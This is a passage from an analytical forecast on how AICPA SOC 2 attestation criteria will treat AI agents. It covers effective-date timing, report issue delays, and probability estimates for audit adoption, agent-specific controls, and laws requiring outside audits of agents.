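- The 2026 attestation proposal would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*.

Umesh's wording matches the attestation proposal, so it may be exact. The calculation below still assumes that the AICPA means periods beginning on or after the date, because a company can't operate a control in a year that has ended. If the final text used the 2018 wording instead, a report on calendar year 2027 would have to follow the new criteria, and customers would see it in March 2028, a year sooner.

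Marcum's *The Evolution Of SOC Reporting* (2025) describes a study of 193 SOC reports by the accounting firm CBIZ CPAs. Auditors issued the reports an average of 69.9 days after the end of the period each covered, and issued 85% within 100 days. The table uses 70 days for this delay.

| Length of report | First period and issue date, as proposed | The same, if the date slips to 30 June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
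| Three months | January to March 2028, issued about 9 June 2028 | July to September 2028, issued about 9 December 2028 |
| Calendar year | 2028, issued about 11 March 2029 | 2029, issued about 11 March 2030 |
| October to September | October 2028 to September 2029, issued about 9 December 2029 | No change |

A six-month slip would therefore cost the customers of a calendar-year company a full year, and cost OneTrust's customers nothing. (OneTrust's own report might also come sooner than the table suggests, since Schellman finished the last one within a month.)

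Such a slip has happened before. The September 2016 draft would have required any report published after mid-June 2018 to use the new criteria. The final version first required them in reports covering periods that ended in mid-December 2018. At the average speed, those reports reached customers in late February 2019, about eight months later than the draft's date. The AICPA has allowed 14 months from draft to effective date this time, compared with nine in the 2015 draft and 21 in the 2016 one, so the schedule is tight but not unusual. The chance of a slip of six months or more is perhaps one in three.

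The first reports could come sooner if vendors adopt the criteria early. Schellman's Collin Varner expects the AICPA to release the criteria in 2027 but warns that they may change before then. If the final text came out on 30 June 2027, a vendor could choose a period from July to September and have a Type 2 report by about 9 December, 15 months before the first compulsory full-year reports. A Type 1 report could come even sooner. The first companies to adopt the criteria will probably be those that have good agent controls and want to show them, so their reports would be a poor guide to what other companies will do.

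### Five predictions

| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AICPA issues final criteria by the end of 2028 with points of focus on at least four of the seven AI topics | 90% |
| A final SOC 2 criterion names AI agents by the end of 2030 | 8% |
| Most SOC 2 Type 2 reports issued to agent vendors in 2029 describe at least one control specific to the agent | 65% |
| In 2030, at least half of the agent vendors with a SOC 2 report also have an accountant's opinion on how the agent behaved in tests | 12% |
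| By the end of 2030, a law in force in the US or the EU requires outside audits of agents because of actions they take, such as making payments | 25% |

The AICPA turned both its 2015 and 2016 drafts into final criteria, and in 2022 it added points of focus on new threats. Companies also have little reason to oppose the new AI topics, because they don't have to meet every point of focus. The AICPA could merge some of the seven AI topics after reading the comments, so the prediction requires only four. Most of the remaining 10% is the chance of a long delay or a decision to move the AI material into a separate guide.

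**A criterion that names agents.** The estimate is far below the 25% to 50% that the lags suggest, because the AICPA tends to keep technologies out of its criteria, as it did in 2022. The AICPA would have to add such a criterion to the current draft during the consultation or wait for another revision. The last full rewrite was about ten years ago, but the AICPA revised the criteria twice in quick succession before that, so another revision by 2030 is possible. Even then, the drafters would probably put agents in another point of focus rather than in a criterion.

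The AICPA is more likely to write separate criteria for agents. It has already done this for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, and the Journal of Accountancy refers to an updated version of those criteria. There is about a 30% chance that the AICPA will issue separate criteria for agents, or formally adopt AIUC's, by the end of 2030. A retailer would then have to ask for a report under those criteria as well, because an ordinary SOC 2 report wouldn't need to follow them.

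**Descriptions of agent oversight.** One sentence saying that staff approve refunds above $100 would be enough to fulfill this prediction, and an agent vendor can hardly describe its system without mentioning the agent. The AICPA's proposed update to the description criteria, which O'Bannon reported in November, may also lead vendors to say more. Descriptions in the CBIZ study averaged 24 pages, so there is room for more detail.

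The timing of the new criteria makes the prediction less likely to come true, though by less than one might expect. Suppose all vendors get yearly reports and their year-ends are spread evenly. About four-fifths of the reports issued in 2029 would then have to use the new criteria if the effective date holds, but only about a third if it slips by six months. A vendor could also describe its "AI features" too vaguely for any reader to identify a control.

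Part of the oversight may appear instead in the report's list of controls that customers have to operate themselves. The SOC 2 reports in the CBIZ study listed an average of 8.9 of these. A vendor could put the $100 limit on that list and say little else about it. The shop would then know that it has to operate that control, but the listing wouldn't count towards the prediction.

Describing a control in an audit report also doesn't guarantee that the auditor tested it. Marcum notes that an auditor sometimes can't sample security incidents because none occurred. The same could happen with an agent's off switch if nobody needed it during the year. The vendor could hold a drill to give the auditor something to test, but an auditor who found no shutdowns to sample might just report that and leave the switch untested.

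Most of these reports are private, so someone would have to collect them to test the prediction. A study half the size of CBIZ's would probably be enough unless the result was close. With 100 randomly chosen reports, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a finding of 55% would be inconclusive.

**Opinions on behaviour.** Accountants have begun to sell services that move towards an opinion on AI behaviour. In November 2026, Schellman's Avani Desai announced a "single examination" of cyber and AI risk, developed with the AICPA and AIUC. In attestation, an examination ends in an accountant's opinion, so the name suggests that the accountant will take responsibility for at least part of the AI review. The opinion may not cover the results of the behavioural tests, however.

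Even if it covers the results, reaching half of the market by 2030 would be very fast. The joint offering is due to launch fully in early 2027, which leaves less than four years for accountants to agree on pass marks, train staff and persuade vendors to pay. Reports on outsourced processing took about 20 years after SAS 44 to become common. A vendor can also satisfy many buyers with a SOC 2 report and a separate AIUC-1 certificate, without the accountant giving an opinion on behaviour.

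Buyers would have to read the exceptions as well as such an opinion anyway, because a report could conclude that the refund agent behaved acceptably and still list ten successful frauds. In the CBIZ study, 54.9% of reports contained at least one exception, but only 10.9% had a qualified opinion. A few reports had many exceptions, mostly within the same criteria or objectives, and still received a clean opinion. Auditors don't have to explain why they chose not to qualify an opinion.

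The prediction about a law covers only laws that respond to what agents do, such as moving money, deleting records or signing contracts. Under a looser reading, it has already come true, because New York City's rules on automated hiring tools can apply to an agent that screens applicants, and the EU requires an outside assessor for some AI in medical devices.

A state legislature could copy the Illinois audit requirement and extend it from developers of large models to companies whose agents can spend more than a set amount. With so many states, one might well try. But most lawmakers have concentrated on large developers, who are fewer and easier to regulate, and companies have a good argument for delay because there are too few auditors. The law would also have to be in force by the end of 2030, so if it allowed two years for preparation, as such laws often do, a state would have to pass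 it by the end of 2028.

### What would change the estimates

Four events before the end of 2028 would justify revising the last four estimates:

- Failure: an agent causes at least $100 million in losses at a company with a clean SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate.
- Demand: a major card company, or several of the largest cyber insurers, start to require outside tests of agents' behaviour.
- Law: a US legislature or the EU passes a law of the kind just described.
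- Scandal: a regulator or court finds that auditors signed off on SOC 2 tests of agents that nobody had run.

| Prediction | Now | Failure | Demand | Law | Scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A SOC 2 criterion names agents | 8% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Most vendors' reports describe agent oversight | 65% | 75% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Opinions routinely cover behaviour | 12% | 18% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
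| A law requires outside audits of agents | 25% | 40% | 25% | 90% | 30% |

The table omits the first prediction because the AICPA will probably finish its text before most of these events could affect it.

A costly failure would mainly affect the law, since past scandals rarely started revisions of audit standards. If the failure came during 2027, the AICPA could respond fairly easily by adding a point of focus on spending limits or off switches. After 2027 it would have to reopen the text, and the ransomware example suggests a wait of about two years. The size of the loss matters because a large loss draws publicity. A thousand shops that each lost $100,000 to false claims would together lose as much as in a single $100 million failure, but they probably wouldn't get a hearing in a legislature.

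If no such failure happens, the estimate for a law should fall. Suppose the chance of such a failure by the end of 2028 is 30%. If the estimate for a law is 25% overall and 40% after a failure, it must be about 19% without one.

Short of a law, demand from insurers or large buyers would do the most to spread accountants' opinions on agents' behaviour, as Microsoft's requirement did for audits of certificate authorities. Such demand could plausibly begin in AIUC's consortium, because its members' companies could stop buying agents that lack outside tests. The estimate rises only to 30% because the buyers might accept AIUC's certificate and never ask for an accountant's opinion on the tests.

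How a law affects opinions depends on whom it allows to do the work. If it accepted only licensed accountants, 30% would be too low. If it relied on independent verification organisations like those California plans to recognise, many vendors might go to them instead, and the estimate should stay near 12%. The table gives the law itself 90% instead of 100% because a court could block it or the legislature could postpone it, as the EU did with its rules for hiring agents.

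Another audit scandal could push buyers toward behavioural testing or away from it. After the allegations against Delve, Lovable was among the customers that announced they were leaving, and by August it was on KPMG's list of AIUC-1 holders. This is only a small hint, because Lovable may have planned to get the certificate anyway, but other companies could also respond to a scandal by looking for stronger evidence. The AICPA would most likely respond by supervising auditors more closely, which wouldn't change the criteria. It had already arranged closer peer review in 2026, and its ethics committee's clarified independence rules for attestation work took effect that June. If the scandal concerned AIUC-1's tests instead, buyers might lose interest in behavioural testing altogether, and the estimate for opinions on behaviour should drop to about 8%.

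Two less dramatic signs will come sooner, by the end of 2027. If the AICPA hasn't issued its final criteria by then, the effective date will almost certainly have slipped, and the estimate for descriptions of agent oversight in 2029 should fall from 65% to about 50%. If the joint offering with AIUC is still a pilot, the estimate for opinions on behaviour by 2030 should be about 6%.
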